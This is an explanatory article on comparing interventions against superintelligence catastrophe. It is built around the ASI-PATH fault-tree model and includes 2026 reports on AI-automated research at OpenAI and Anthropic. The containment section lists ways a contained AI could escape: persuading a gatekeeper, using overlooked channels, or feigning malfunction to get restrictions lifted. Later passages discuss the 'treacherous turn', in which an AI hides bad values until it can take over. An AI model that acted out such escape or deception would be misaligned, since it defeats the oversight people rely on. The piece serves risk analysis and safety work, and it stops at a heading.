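# Interventions on AI research and development that could reduce the risk of superintelligence catastrophe, and how to compare them

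## What catastrophe is meant, and which decisions in AI development could prevent it?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that is significantly more capable than humans in all respects that matter for acting in the world. Computers have outperformed people at single tasks for decades, beginning with arithmetic, but people stayed in charge because each machine was good at only a few things. People might lose control to a system that could plan, invent and persuade better than any human. A superintelligence catastrophe is a global catastrophe, up to human extinction, caused by a superintelligence that humans can no longer stop. The term excludes other harms that people fear from AI, such as mass unemployment or criminals' use of weaker systems.

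An intervention is an action that a decision maker takes to lower the probability of that catastrophe. AI developers generally do not want to harm anyone. The danger comes from accidents and unintended consequences, so changing how developers organise their work could help prevent it.

### From a self-improving system to catastrophe

The most discussed route to disaster runs through AI that improves AI. Two risk analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, divide it into five steps:

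1. Humans create a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own software or hardware.
2. The seed AI produces a more intelligent successor, which produces a more intelligent one again. This process is recursive self-improvement, and the resulting climb in intelligence is the takeoff.
3. The takeoff results in one or more superintelligences.
4. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination.
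5. It uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

This route needs every step, so blocking any one of them closes it. It could start with what Bostrom described as a "self-improvement specialist", a seed AI that is below human level in most respects but gifted at coding and AI research. The last step could happen without malice. In an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a machine whose only goal is to win at chess would, with enough power, keep taking humanity's resources to improve its play, regardless of the harm to people. People would have time to step in during a slow takeoff, but not during a very fast one. A later chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), also allows for a superintelligence that humans build directly, without a self-improving seed.

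Between steps four and five, Barrett and Baum assume that a superintelligence with decisive strategic advantage is not in itself a catastrophe. On this view, humanity could lose control of its own destiny and still fare well if the system's goals happened to be good. They call the assumption contestable and do not endorse it, but they adopt it because much of the literature does so in effect.

Some experts would contest it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of one, the "extinction doctrine", expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and end up either extinct or permanently disempowered. Anyone who puts permanent disempowerment beside extinction will regard step four as the disaster, provided that nobody can reverse it. OpenAI also treats control as a separate requirement. It wrote in *AI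 progress and recommendations* that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". Aligning a system means giving it goals that fit human intentions. Adherents of the opposing "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a large share of human tasks without reshaping or ending civilisation, so they think the chain breaks well before step four.

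### How much AI research already runs on AI

So far, there is evidence only about the first two steps. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Humans still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In a follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026 the share of tasks that agents (AI programs that carry out work with little supervision) finished on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours. Success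 rates varied widely by type of task, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

The AI laboratory Anthropic rated its model Claude as leading 26 percent of the laboratory's AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). None of that work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

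Companies' assessments of themselves are weak evidence, so the best available check is an eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) had not caused it. Outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish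 defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026 the company judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the first judgement concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

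The investor Ben Horowitz denies that this is the beginning of a takeoff. EconoTimes reported that he lists four conditions for models to build improved successors and considers all of them unmet. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei agreed on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor, but added that "it may be capable of it in the near future", a remark that Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes sceptically. Whether a takeoff follows depends largely on bottlenecks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing part of researchers' effort and slow progress, and expects limits on compute to slow it further. METR looked for significant bottlenecks of this sort at Anthropic and saw no evidence of them. A doubled pace with people still in charge is far from the full form of step two, but it does mean that laboratories are already deciding,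 month by month, how much of their research to hand over and under what precautions.

### Where one can act, and who decides

Barrett and Baum distinguish two ways to reduce the risk. Designers can give the AI system safe goals or restrict what it is able to do. People can also influence the research and development process: which projects go ahead, who pays for them, what precautions they take, and how fast they move. This second approach resembles the management of other emerging technologies, such as synthetic biology, so analysts can borrow existing methods.

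The two places are connected. Barrett and Baum describe the risk as a race in which safety measures must be ready before superintelligence arrives. Funding can speed up the safety work, and regulation can hold back the riskiest projects. Even an excellent safety mechanism lowers the risk only if the developers of the most advanced systems install it, and that decision is also part of the human process.

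Barrett and Baum's lists of decision makers include governments, companies, universities, funding bodies, civil society and AI researchers. Compute suppliers also belong on these lists, because nobody can train an advanced system without hardware.

| Decision maker | What it controls | What lies outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Which systems to train, with what safeguards; when to pause or release; how much research to hand to AI | What rival laboratories do in the meantime |
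| Governments | Laws within their territory, public money, treaties, covert action against dangerous projects | Research abroad and in secret |
| Funders | Which projects receive money, and on what conditions | Whether the money produces a working safety method in time |
| Chip and cloud companies | Who can buy or rent compute, and how much | Hardware that customers already own |
| Researchers | What they work on, publish, report or refuse to do | Their employers' final decisions |
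| Outside evaluators and civil society | Independent assessments and public pressure | Access to the evidence, which companies grant |

Barrett and Baum mention covert action because of Stuxnet, the computer virus that reportedly set back Iran's nuclear programme. They note that it would likely provoke a public backlash, make project leaders more determined, and give dangerous projects an incentive to hide.

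Laboratories can act fastest because they need nobody's permission to stop. After a July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security in its research environments. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date, so the only evidence of the delay is Anthropic's own documents.

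Agreement between the groups is harder to reach. The Indian Express reported that when Amodei called on all the leading laboratories to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed. An option that depends on chip makers or the United States government is therefore less likely to happen than one a laboratory can carry out alone, and any estimate of its benefit has to account for that lower probability.

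### Stating the effect of an intervention

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of a superintelligence catastrophe this century is 20 percent if nobody adopts a certain safety rule, and 15 percent if the leading laboratories adopt it. Both figures are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities on the supposition that something else is the case. With C for the catastrophe, they look like this:

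P(C | no rule) = 0.20 and P(C | rule) = 0.15

The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if the intervention is not carried out. If an intervention lowers that probability from 20 percent to 15 percent, the absolute risk reduction is 5 percentage points. The relative risk reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the baseline risk, 5 ÷ 20, or 25 percent.

The distinction matters when people disagree about the baseline risk. Someone who puts it at 2 percent may agree that the rule removes a quarter of the risk, but would estimate the reduction at half a percentage point, a tenth of the first estimate.

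An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, so it accounts for both the stakes and the chance of success. If a rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points but has an even chance of adoption, a campaign for it brings an expected reduction of 2.5 points. Comparing that reduction with a cost in money requires a price on the catastrophe, and the published figures are of little help. Barrett and Baum found values for preventing human extinction that ranged from $600 trillion to infinity. A 5-point reduction is worth $30 trillion at the low end, but if the value is infinite, every reduction is worth infinitely much and the method cannot rank the options. Barrett and Baum suggest leaving the catastrophe unpriced and looking for the cheapest way to avoid it.

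A decision maker also needs to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the decision and what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation pays for the rule's adoption, but there was a 40 percent chance that somebody else would have paid. Without the foundation, the risk would have been 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 20 = 18 percent. The foundation therefore reduced the risk by 3 percentage points, although the rule itself reduces it by 5, from 20 percent to 15.

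Measures can lose part of their effect as people work around them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, processor allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction may well have been worthwhile, since Astra was the model that caused concern, but it barely reduced the total amount of training.

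The definition of catastrophe also affects how interventions compare. Suppose the invented 20 percent risk combines a 40 percent chance that a superintelligence gains decisive strategic advantage with a 50 percent chance that it then causes disaster. Research that makes its goals safer might cut the second figure to 37.5 percent, while a limit on development might cut the first to 30 percent. On Barrett and Baum's assumption, the two measures are equally good because each lowers the risk to 15 percent. But if the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control, the baseline risk is 40 percent, and only the limit on development reduces it, to 30 percent.

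## How does an intervention appear in a risk model?

A risk model breaks a catastrophe down into the events that would have to happen for it to occur. An intervention appears in the model as a choice that makes one or more of those events less likely. Barrett and Baum built such a model for superintelligence, called the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH). It combines two kinds of diagram long used in other fields: a fault tree, which shows how the catastrophe could come about, and influence diagrams, which show where people could act to prevent it.

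### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts with the outcome that people want to avoid, the top event, and works down to its causes. Logic gates state how the causes combine:

- Under an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen.
- Under an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough.
- A NOT gate reverses a condition, so the event above requires that the one below does not happen.

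In a simple tree for a hospital blackout, the hospital goes dark if the public supply fails AND the backup generator fails. The generator fails if its tank is empty OR its engine does not start. The tree shows that a full tank does not prevent a blackout if the public supply fails and the engine does not start, while a public supply that never fails would prevent one whatever state the generator is in. If the tree included a technician who might repair the generator in time, it would need a NOT gate, because the blackout happens only if the repair does not. Risk analysts have drawn trees like this for nuclear power plants, homeland security and nuclear war.

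An influence diagram shows what affects what. Its decision nodes represent choices, such as how often to test an engine, and its chance nodes represent things that nobody in the model chooses, such as whether the engine starts. An arrow from the testing node to the starting node means that the probability of the engine starting depends on how often it is tested. Without decision nodes, the diagram would be a Bayesian network, which maps uncertain quantities and the dependences between them.

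A gate represents a logical rule, such as that the hospital is dark once the public supply and the generator have both failed. An arrow represents an influence on how likely an event is. Monthly tests, for example, make a failed start less likely without ruling it out. In ASI-PATH, vertical lines connect the events of the fault tree, and horizontal arrows run from each intervention to the events it influences.

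### The six conditions for a catastrophe

ASI-PATH's top event is a superintelligence catastrophe. It happens if a superintelligence gains decisive strategic advantage over humanity and then acts unsafely. Three conditions lie behind each half, which makes six in all:

1. **Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.** Barrett and Baum cite Bringsjord and co-authors, who argued in 2012 that it is far from certain that humans could create human-level AI, or that such a system could go on to create better ones.
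2. **Somebody builds a seed AI.**
3. **Containment fails.** Containment is any measure that keeps an AI from gaining decisive strategic advantage. It can stop the takeoff itself or restrict the superintelligence that results.
4. **Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.**
5. **The AI does not make its own goals safe.** Some writers expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative for game-theoretical reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro, among others, think that catastrophe is likely unless people make a dedicated effort to prevent it.
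6. **Nothing deters the superintelligence.** To deter an agent is to convince it that an action is against its own interest. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence with decisive strategic advantage.

The catastrophe requires all six conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) state that all the gates at this level are AND gates, which is why an analyst can multiply the six probabilities. They introduce the third as the probability that the AI "is contained", but this must be a slip, because the product makes sense only with the probability that containment fails, and they later treat it that way.

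Barrett and Baum extend three of the six conditions downwards. Any of several routes is enough to produce a seed AI. Developers could design a general AI at roughly human level, or one could emerge from a network of AI systems. Developers could also build a self-improvement specialist, or a "neuromorphic" system that copies only part of the human brain's workings. Whole brain emulation, a software copy of an entire human brain, would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital representation, and running it as a simulation. Catch-all nodes cover any other designs.

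The containment branch separates the takeoff from what follows it. Barrett and Baum call a very fast takeoff "hard" and a slow one "soft". Either could happen because the AI obtains more hardware, develops faster hardware or writes smarter software, so the model has six takeoff scenarios. After a takeoff, containment fails if the developers never used any or if the superintelligence escapes. Developers might skip containment because they lack the ability, doubt that it would work, or want their system to gain decisive strategic advantage. A contained system could escape by persuading a gatekeeper, using a channel the designers overlooked, or pretending to malfunction until someone switches off the restrictions.

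The branch on human attempts at safe goals reflects a dispute in the literature of the time. Some researchers wanted developers to prove mathematically, before launch, that the safety measures were correct, for instance that the system would keep its goals while it improved itself. Others thought people could steer the AI's goals during a soft takeoff with rewards and punishments, somewhat as parents raise a child. The branch has a node for each of these methods and a third for all others. Barrett and Baum list five ways each can fail: nobody attempts the method, its theory is wrong, someone implements it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these failures can happen before or during the takeoff.

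### Where the five interventions act

Barrett and Baum attach five decision nodes to the tree.

| Intervention | Events that its arrows point to |
|---|---|
| Risk review boards | Each route to a seed AI; creation of a superintelligence without containment |
| Encouraging safety research | 30 ways in which attempts at safe goals can fail |
| Human enhancement | The three soft takeoff scenarios |
| AI confinement | Escape from containment |
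| AI enforcement | Escape from containment |

A review board would assess how risky a research project is and could recommend that the work stop or that funders withdraw. The United States Department of Health and Human Services similarly reviews biomedical research that others could misuse, which helps determine which projects receive money and what safety procedures they must follow. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the boards to each bottom node of the seed AI branch because the effect could differ from route to route. A board might work well against neuromorphic AI, which could require large dedicated projects, but badly against an AI that emerges from existing infrastructure such as the internet. With a single arrow to "somebody builds a seed AI", the analyst would have to average these effects, and the model would not show that developers might switch to another route when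 a board blocks one. The remaining arrow runs from the boards to the containment branch because boards could require every project to include some form of containment.

Safety research needs 30 arrows (3 × 5 × 2) because the model has three kinds of method, five ways for each to fail, and two periods in which the failure can happen. Before a takeoff, it may be relatively easy to encourage developers to at least attempt a mathematical proof. Once a takeoff is under way, there may be no time to fix a faulty theory of how to steer the AI's goals. The first arrow would therefore be strong and the second weak, although a funder might budget for both as "safety research".

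The tree also shows how the value of research on one method depends on the other two. An AND gate has to join the three methods' failures because "nobody attempts the method" counts as a failure of that method. With an OR gate, a team that made its AI safe by steering its goals would still count as having failed if it had not tried a mathematical proof. With an AND gate, one successful method is enough, so research on one method is less valuable if another is already likely to work.

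Human enhancement means anything that helps people keep up with AI, such as brain-computer interfaces or mind uploading (transferring a person's mind to a computer). Its arrows point only to soft takeoffs, because a hard takeoff would be too fast even for enhanced humans. Barrett and Baum suggest that enhancement might work better against an AI that develops faster hardware than against one that writes smarter software, since people could control access to the equipment for making hardware. If the necessary technology doesn't exist before the first seed AI, which is possible, enhancement would have no effect.

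Enhancement could also increase the risk, because enhanced humans might build an unsafe superintelligence. Mind uploading is an especially difficult case because it would require much the same technology as whole brain emulation, which is one of the model's routes to a seed AI. An arrow for uploading research should therefore also point to that route, with the opposite sign.

Confinement restricts the AI through its own hardware or software. Designers could, for example, build a system that only answers questions, or keep a system disconnected from the outside world while they test it. In AI enforcement, one or more AIs prevent others from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The enforcers must be motivated and able to do so. If the first AI to pull ahead can keep its lead, that AI must already be an enforcer, because it will be too late to build one afterward.

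A full diagram would need several arrows for enforcement, because it could affect the tree in several places. An enforcer able to stop a superintelligence might hold decisive strategic advantage itself, and humanity's safety would then depend on the enforcer's goals. Barrett and Baum also mention enforcement among the adversaries that could interfere with another AI's safe goals. But an enforcer might also deter a superintelligence that has already escaped, since Baum and colleagues allow for deterrence by another AI.

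None of the five interventions has an arrow to the possibility of superintelligence, to the AI's correction of its own goals, or to deterrence, and none acts directly on a hard takeoff. Barrett and Baum say that their arrows are illustrative and that interventions can influence other events too. One missing arrow would run from research on how to evaluate an AI's values to containment. Baum and colleagues argue that containment is more likely to succeed if people can recognise an AI's bad values while the system is still too weak to resist, so this research would strengthen containment in addition to any effect it has on the values themselves.

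### Alternatives or joint requirements

An intervention's value depends on the gate above the event it acts on, so replacing "or" with "and" can change that value a lot. Barrett and Baum describe containment in both ways. They write that "containment fails if takeoff limits fail or if superintelligence containment fails", which is an OR gate, but their next sentence restates this as a case in which a seed AI takes off and the resulting superintelligence is not contained, which is an AND gate. Both the April 2016 version and the final version of February 2017 contain the contradiction.

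The AND reading makes sense because if developers failed to prevent a takeoff but confined the resulting superintelligence perfectly, it would not gain decisive strategic advantage, and containment as Barrett and Baum define it would have succeeded. Baum and colleagues likewise say that containment can work either by limiting self-improvement or by preventing a superintelligence from gaining the advantage.

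The two readings have opposite implications for a decision maker. Under the AND gate, takeoff limits and confinement back each other up, so perfecting either one would be enough to prevent catastrophe. Under an OR gate, both would have to work, so money spent on confinement would be wasted unless someone also found a way to prevent every takeoff.

In a second diagram of goal safety, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave the choice of gate open. The diagram sorts measures by when people apply them. Developers can build four kinds of measure into the seed AI before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and a catch-all for others. People can take further measures during the takeoff. The lower gate joins the four kinds built in before launch, and the upper gate joins that group to the measures taken during takeoff. Both gates are marked "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether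 the measures are alternatives or all necessary.

The gates are easy to misread because they join failures. If every measure has to fail before the goals become unsafe, which is an AND gate, then a single success is enough. If one failure makes the goals unsafe, which is an OR gate, then every measure must succeed. Suppose, as an illustration, that researchers solve goal stability completely and everything else fails:

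| Upper gate | Lower gate | What safe goals require | Does goal stability alone suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | Any one built-in measure, or measures during takeoff | Yes |
| AND | OR | All four built-in measures, or measures during takeoff | No |
| OR | AND | Any one built-in measure, plus measures during takeoff | No |
| OR | OR | All four built-in measures, plus measures during takeoff | No |

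The same research success removes the danger in one case and achieves nothing by itself in the other three. Barrett and Baum propose running the model with each combination of gates, perhaps giving each a probability. They use the term "model uncertainty" for doubt about the model's structure rather than its numbers, and name it as one of the main things future research could reduce.

Their own examples suggest that the true structure is a mixture. Safe goals may be useless if they do not remain stable, and stability does not help if the goals are bad, so these two form a pair. Openness to training matters only if people then train the AI during the takeoff, so these two form another pair. Either pair might be enough. A fault tree would represent this as an AND gate over two OR gates. The second pair spans the division between measures before launch and measures during takeoff, and it is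 unavailable in a hard takeoff, when there is no time to train anything. The value of research on openness to training therefore depends on the speed of the takeoff, which is in a different branch of the model.

### How to add other options

Barrett and Baum took much of their list from *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey with more than 250 references. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability in all respects. Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that make the AI safe from within. The societal actions ranged from ignoring the problem to banning AGI. A ban is not among ASI-PATH's five interventions, although Barrett and Baum's companion chapter names abstention from developing superintelligence as an important class of options.

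To add an option, the analyst draws a decision node, works out which events the option could influence, and gives the arrow to each event its own strength and sign. Restrictions on compute are a good test of this procedure because the model has no node for them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit training compute, track chips and ban certain research. It would halt dangerous advances while people kept access to current, safe applications.

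One set of arrows would run from the compute restriction to the routes to a seed AI. These would be strong for a brain simulation that requires enormous amounts of hardware, but weak for what Barrett and Baum call an "insight" breakthrough, a better algorithm that does not need advanced hardware. Another set would run from the restriction to the takeoff scenarios in which an AI exploits abundant hardware, including the hard version, which none of the original five interventions reaches.

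The strength of these arrows depends on the details of the restriction. Barrett and Baum note that an AI able to reach more hardware than its designers intended could probably reach much of the world's hardware at once. A cap on individual training runs that lets chips accumulate in data centres would therefore do little against this kind of takeoff, even if it made a seed AI harder to build. Scher and colleagues' bans on research would need their own decision node, with arrows to the scenarios in which software improves, so a single treaty may appear in the model as several interventions.

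A slowdown of AI development is harder to represent in a static fault tree, because it changes when events happen and the tree does not include dates. Suppose a laboratory would build a seed AI in 2032 and researchers would have a working safety method in 2034. A three-year slowdown moves the seed AI to 2035, after the safety method, provided that safety research does not slow down too. If the method would take until 2040, the same slowdown only postpones the danger. The tree contains the same events in both cases. An analyst could lower the probability that attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, but would have to work out the size of the change outside the tree.

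An event tree, which branches forward from the present into possible outcomes, can represent dates. Barrett and Baum sketch one for the year of an insight breakthrough, with a branch and a probability for every year from 2015 to 2100. An analyst could model a slowdown as a decision that moves probability from earlier branches to later ones. A second event tree would give the possible dates of a safety method, and the analyst would add up the probabilities of the combinations in which the method arrives too late.

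Timing also affects the takeoff. Barrett and Baum cite suggestions that an early seed AI would be more likely to have a soft takeoff, because it would run on slower hardware and use less advanced programming tools. If so, a slowdown would give safety researchers more time but could leave people less time to react once the takeoff began. If hardware kept improving during the slowdown, the model would need an arrow from the slowdown to a higher probability of a hard takeoff. A compute restriction over the same period could weaken that effect, so an analyst should test the two options together as well as separately.

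### What the tree leaves out

ASI-PATH describes only one form of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that some researchers use the phrase for a powerful AI that suddenly breaks out of a developer's laboratory, while others mean a gradual disempowerment of humanity as society comes to depend on AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a gradual pathway in which useful AI systems spread through the economy and displace workers, who can no longer afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. This can happen without anyone building a seed AI or any single system taking over, so a policy could block all six of ASI-PATH's conditions and still leave this pathway open.

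The two forms also call for different interventions. Chin places most measures against a sudden takeover upstream, such as halting development when automated research approaches dangerous levels. Gradual loss of control is harder to prevent upstream because people want AI systems that are good at many tasks, so much of the work would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs. Chin considers traditional risk methods suitable for direct causal chains. Where feedback and many agents cause the harm, Chin recommends systems-theoretic process analysis, which studies how the parts of a system interact. By this division, a fault tree suits the sudden takeover that Barrett and Baum set out to study but would be a poor tool for gradual loss of control.

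ASI-PATH also omits rivalry between developers. It represents whether somebody builds a superintelligence without containment, but not how many laboratories could do so. If nine laboratories out of ten contain their systems, the tenth can still cause the catastrophe. An analyst could repeat the tree for each laboratory and join the copies with an OR gate. In their companion chapter, Barrett and Baum suggest instead including the rate at which new groups appear that would try to build superintelligence if they had the resources. Both methods would still need arrows between the laboratories, because a pause at one may lead another to speed up or pause too.

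Even within its own scenario, the model relies on assumptions that may not hold for AI. In a presentation, AVIATE (2024) at the University of Illinois lists assumptions of traditional safety analysis, including that losses come from component failures and that these failures are random and independent. It then asks whether software and humans behave this way. These assumptions would fit a superintelligence particularly badly. In a scenario of Bostrom's that Baum and colleagues discuss, an AI pretends to share human values until it is strong enough to take over. This deception would both convince developers that the AI's goals were safe and persuade them to relax its containment, so two safeguards that look separate in the tree would fail together.

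The risk model has no separate branch for present-day training methods. Laboratories now shape an AI model's behaviour mainly by training it on large amounts of data and on ratings of its answers. They do this before release and without a mathematical proof, so this training fits neither of the two schools in the goal-safety branch and belongs in the catch-all node for other methods. Barrett and Baum knew of no prominent examples when they created that node. An updated risk model would have to divide that node into the ways such training can fail.

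The seed AI node also needs revision. Its only two states are "built" and "not built", which makes it hard to represent laboratories gradually handing their research over to AI. A node with several levels of research automation would fit better, and it would let an analyst attach an intervention, such as a pause or an outside review, to the level at which it is meant to start.

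## How much does an intervention change the probability once numbers are entered?

Barrett and Baum published ASI-PATH without probabilities, because estimating them properly would have taken much more research. In 2017, Baum and colleagues entered a first set, based on a published dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, to show how much the estimated risk depends on which expert one believes. They have little confidence in the results as forecasts, but the figures are still useful for calculating how a change in one part of the model affects the total risk.

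### The dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel in numbers

ASI-PATH multiplies six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set three of them to 1: the probabilities that superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, that somebody builds a seed AI that improves itself, and that nothing deters the resulting superintelligence. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the other three.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time to contain it. Bostrom thinks a deceptive AI could hide them, a scenario he calls the "treacherous turn". Goertzel thinks an AI of middling intelligence could not keep up the deception and would give itself away first. Noticing bad values is only one part of containment, so Baum and colleagues set the probabilities that containment fails close together, at 0.6 for Bostrom's view and 0.5 for Goertzel's.

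The gap is wider on whether humans can make an AI's goals safe. Bostrom argues that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. Goertzel considers human values harder for an AI to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard, since AI systems are getting better at learning complex things. The probability of failure is 0.9 under Bostrom's view and 0.4 under Goertzel's.

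If humans fail, the AI might still correct its own goals. Bostrom expects an AI to protect its goals from change, because its future self will pursue them only if it still has them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, although he concedes that these could include some that people today would find abhorrent. The probability that the AI fails to correct its goals is set at 0.95 for Bostrom's view and 0.5 for Goertzel's.

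Baum and colleagues inferred these figures, which Bostrom and Goertzel did not supply, from the two men's arguments. They then weighted each position by how plausible they themselves found it.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
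| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | | | 0.25 |

The combined figure for containment, for example, is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The two experts' totals differ by a factor of five, but containment contributes little to the difference. Bostrom's figure for containment is only 1.2 times Goertzel's, while his figure is 2.25 times Goertzel's for human attempts to make the goals safe and 1.9 times for the AI's own correction.

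Some of the weights now look doubtful. Baum and colleagues gave more weight to Goertzel's estimate on containment partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) cite later experiments as tentative evidence that capable systems may pretend to share human goals. Swapping the two weights on containment would raise the total only from 25 to 29 percent, because the experts' figures are close. Swapping the weights on the AI's own correction would lower it to 15 percent.

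If both experts get equal weight on each of the three conditions, the total risk is 26 percent. This calculation allows Bostrom to be right about one condition and Goertzel about another. If one of them were right about all three, and each were equally likely to be that one, the risk would be the average of their totals, about 31 percent.

Baum and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could justify extensive government regulation, but they attach several caveats to their numbers. They set three probabilities to 1 without justification. Two of these may be close to 1, since they expect self-improvement to be possible and deterrence to fail. The third is the chance that somebody builds a seed AI, which they regard as "by no means guaranteed", so the combined probability of 25 percent is probably too high. If the chance of a seed AI were 50 percent, the combined probability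 would be 13 percent.

They also made the estimates with little effort, and some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A single very low factor would make the whole product very low, which is another reason to suspect an overestimate. Both experts could be wrong, in which case the risk could be almost anything between 0 and 1. The risk would also vary between seed AIs, depending on their design and the precautions around them.

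Because the seed AI probability is set to 1, the 25 percent is the risk if somebody builds a seed AI. A review board or compute restriction that halved the chance of that would halve the total risk, even though it would do nothing to improve containment or the AI's goals.

### What a cut to one factor is worth

The risk is a product of three factors, so cutting any one of them by a given proportion cuts the risk by the same proportion. With the combined figures, the risk is 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.254, and halving any one factor reduces it to 0.127.

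The effect of a cut in percentage points depends on which factor it applies to. Taking 20 points off the probability that containment fails lowers the total probability by 10 points. The same cut lowers the total by 9 points when applied to the probability that humans fail to make the goals safe, and by 6 when applied to the probability that the AI fails to correct itself. The total falls more when the factor is smaller, because 20 points are then a larger share of it.

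Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) apply the same rule to human extinction in general. They multiply the probabilities that a danger gets past each of three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. They advise asking which of these probabilities people can halve the most times. A probability close to 100 percent is usually a poor candidate. For example, a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting the asteroid or securing food supplies than on trying to limit the spread of the damage.

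In the 2017 figures, the AI's failure to correct its own goals is the factor closest to 100 percent. Halving it would mean raising the chance of successful correction from under 10 percent to about 55 percent. Halving the probability that containment fails would mean raising its success rate from 49 to about 75 percent. That sounds more achievable, but the arithmetic doesn't measure how difficult either change would be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also expect diminishing returns, because the cheapest improvements to each layer come first, so a large enough budget should go to all the layers.

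Halving the probability that containment fails would halve the risk using either expert's figures. The risk would fall by about 26 percentage points using Bostrom's figures, but by only 5 using Goertzel's.

Two interventions together lower the risk by less than the sum of their separate effects, because they would prevent some of the same catastrophes. If one halves the probability that containment fails and another halves the probability that humans fail to make the goals safe, each alone lowers the total risk by 12.7 percentage points. Together they leave a quarter of the original risk, a probability of about 6 percent, although the two separate reductions add up to all of it.

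In general, if one measure removes a share *a* of the risk and another removes a share *b* by acting on a different factor, the remaining share is

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + *ab*

Together, the two measures therefore remove *a* + *b* − *ab* of the risk. Cuts of 40 and 30 percent remove 58 percent of the risk rather than 70. If two foundations each fund one of the measures and claim the full effect it would have had alone, their claims add up to more than the total reduction in risk. The overlap *ab* matters mainly for large cuts, since two cuts of 1 percent still remove 1.99 percent.

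### The confinement trade-off

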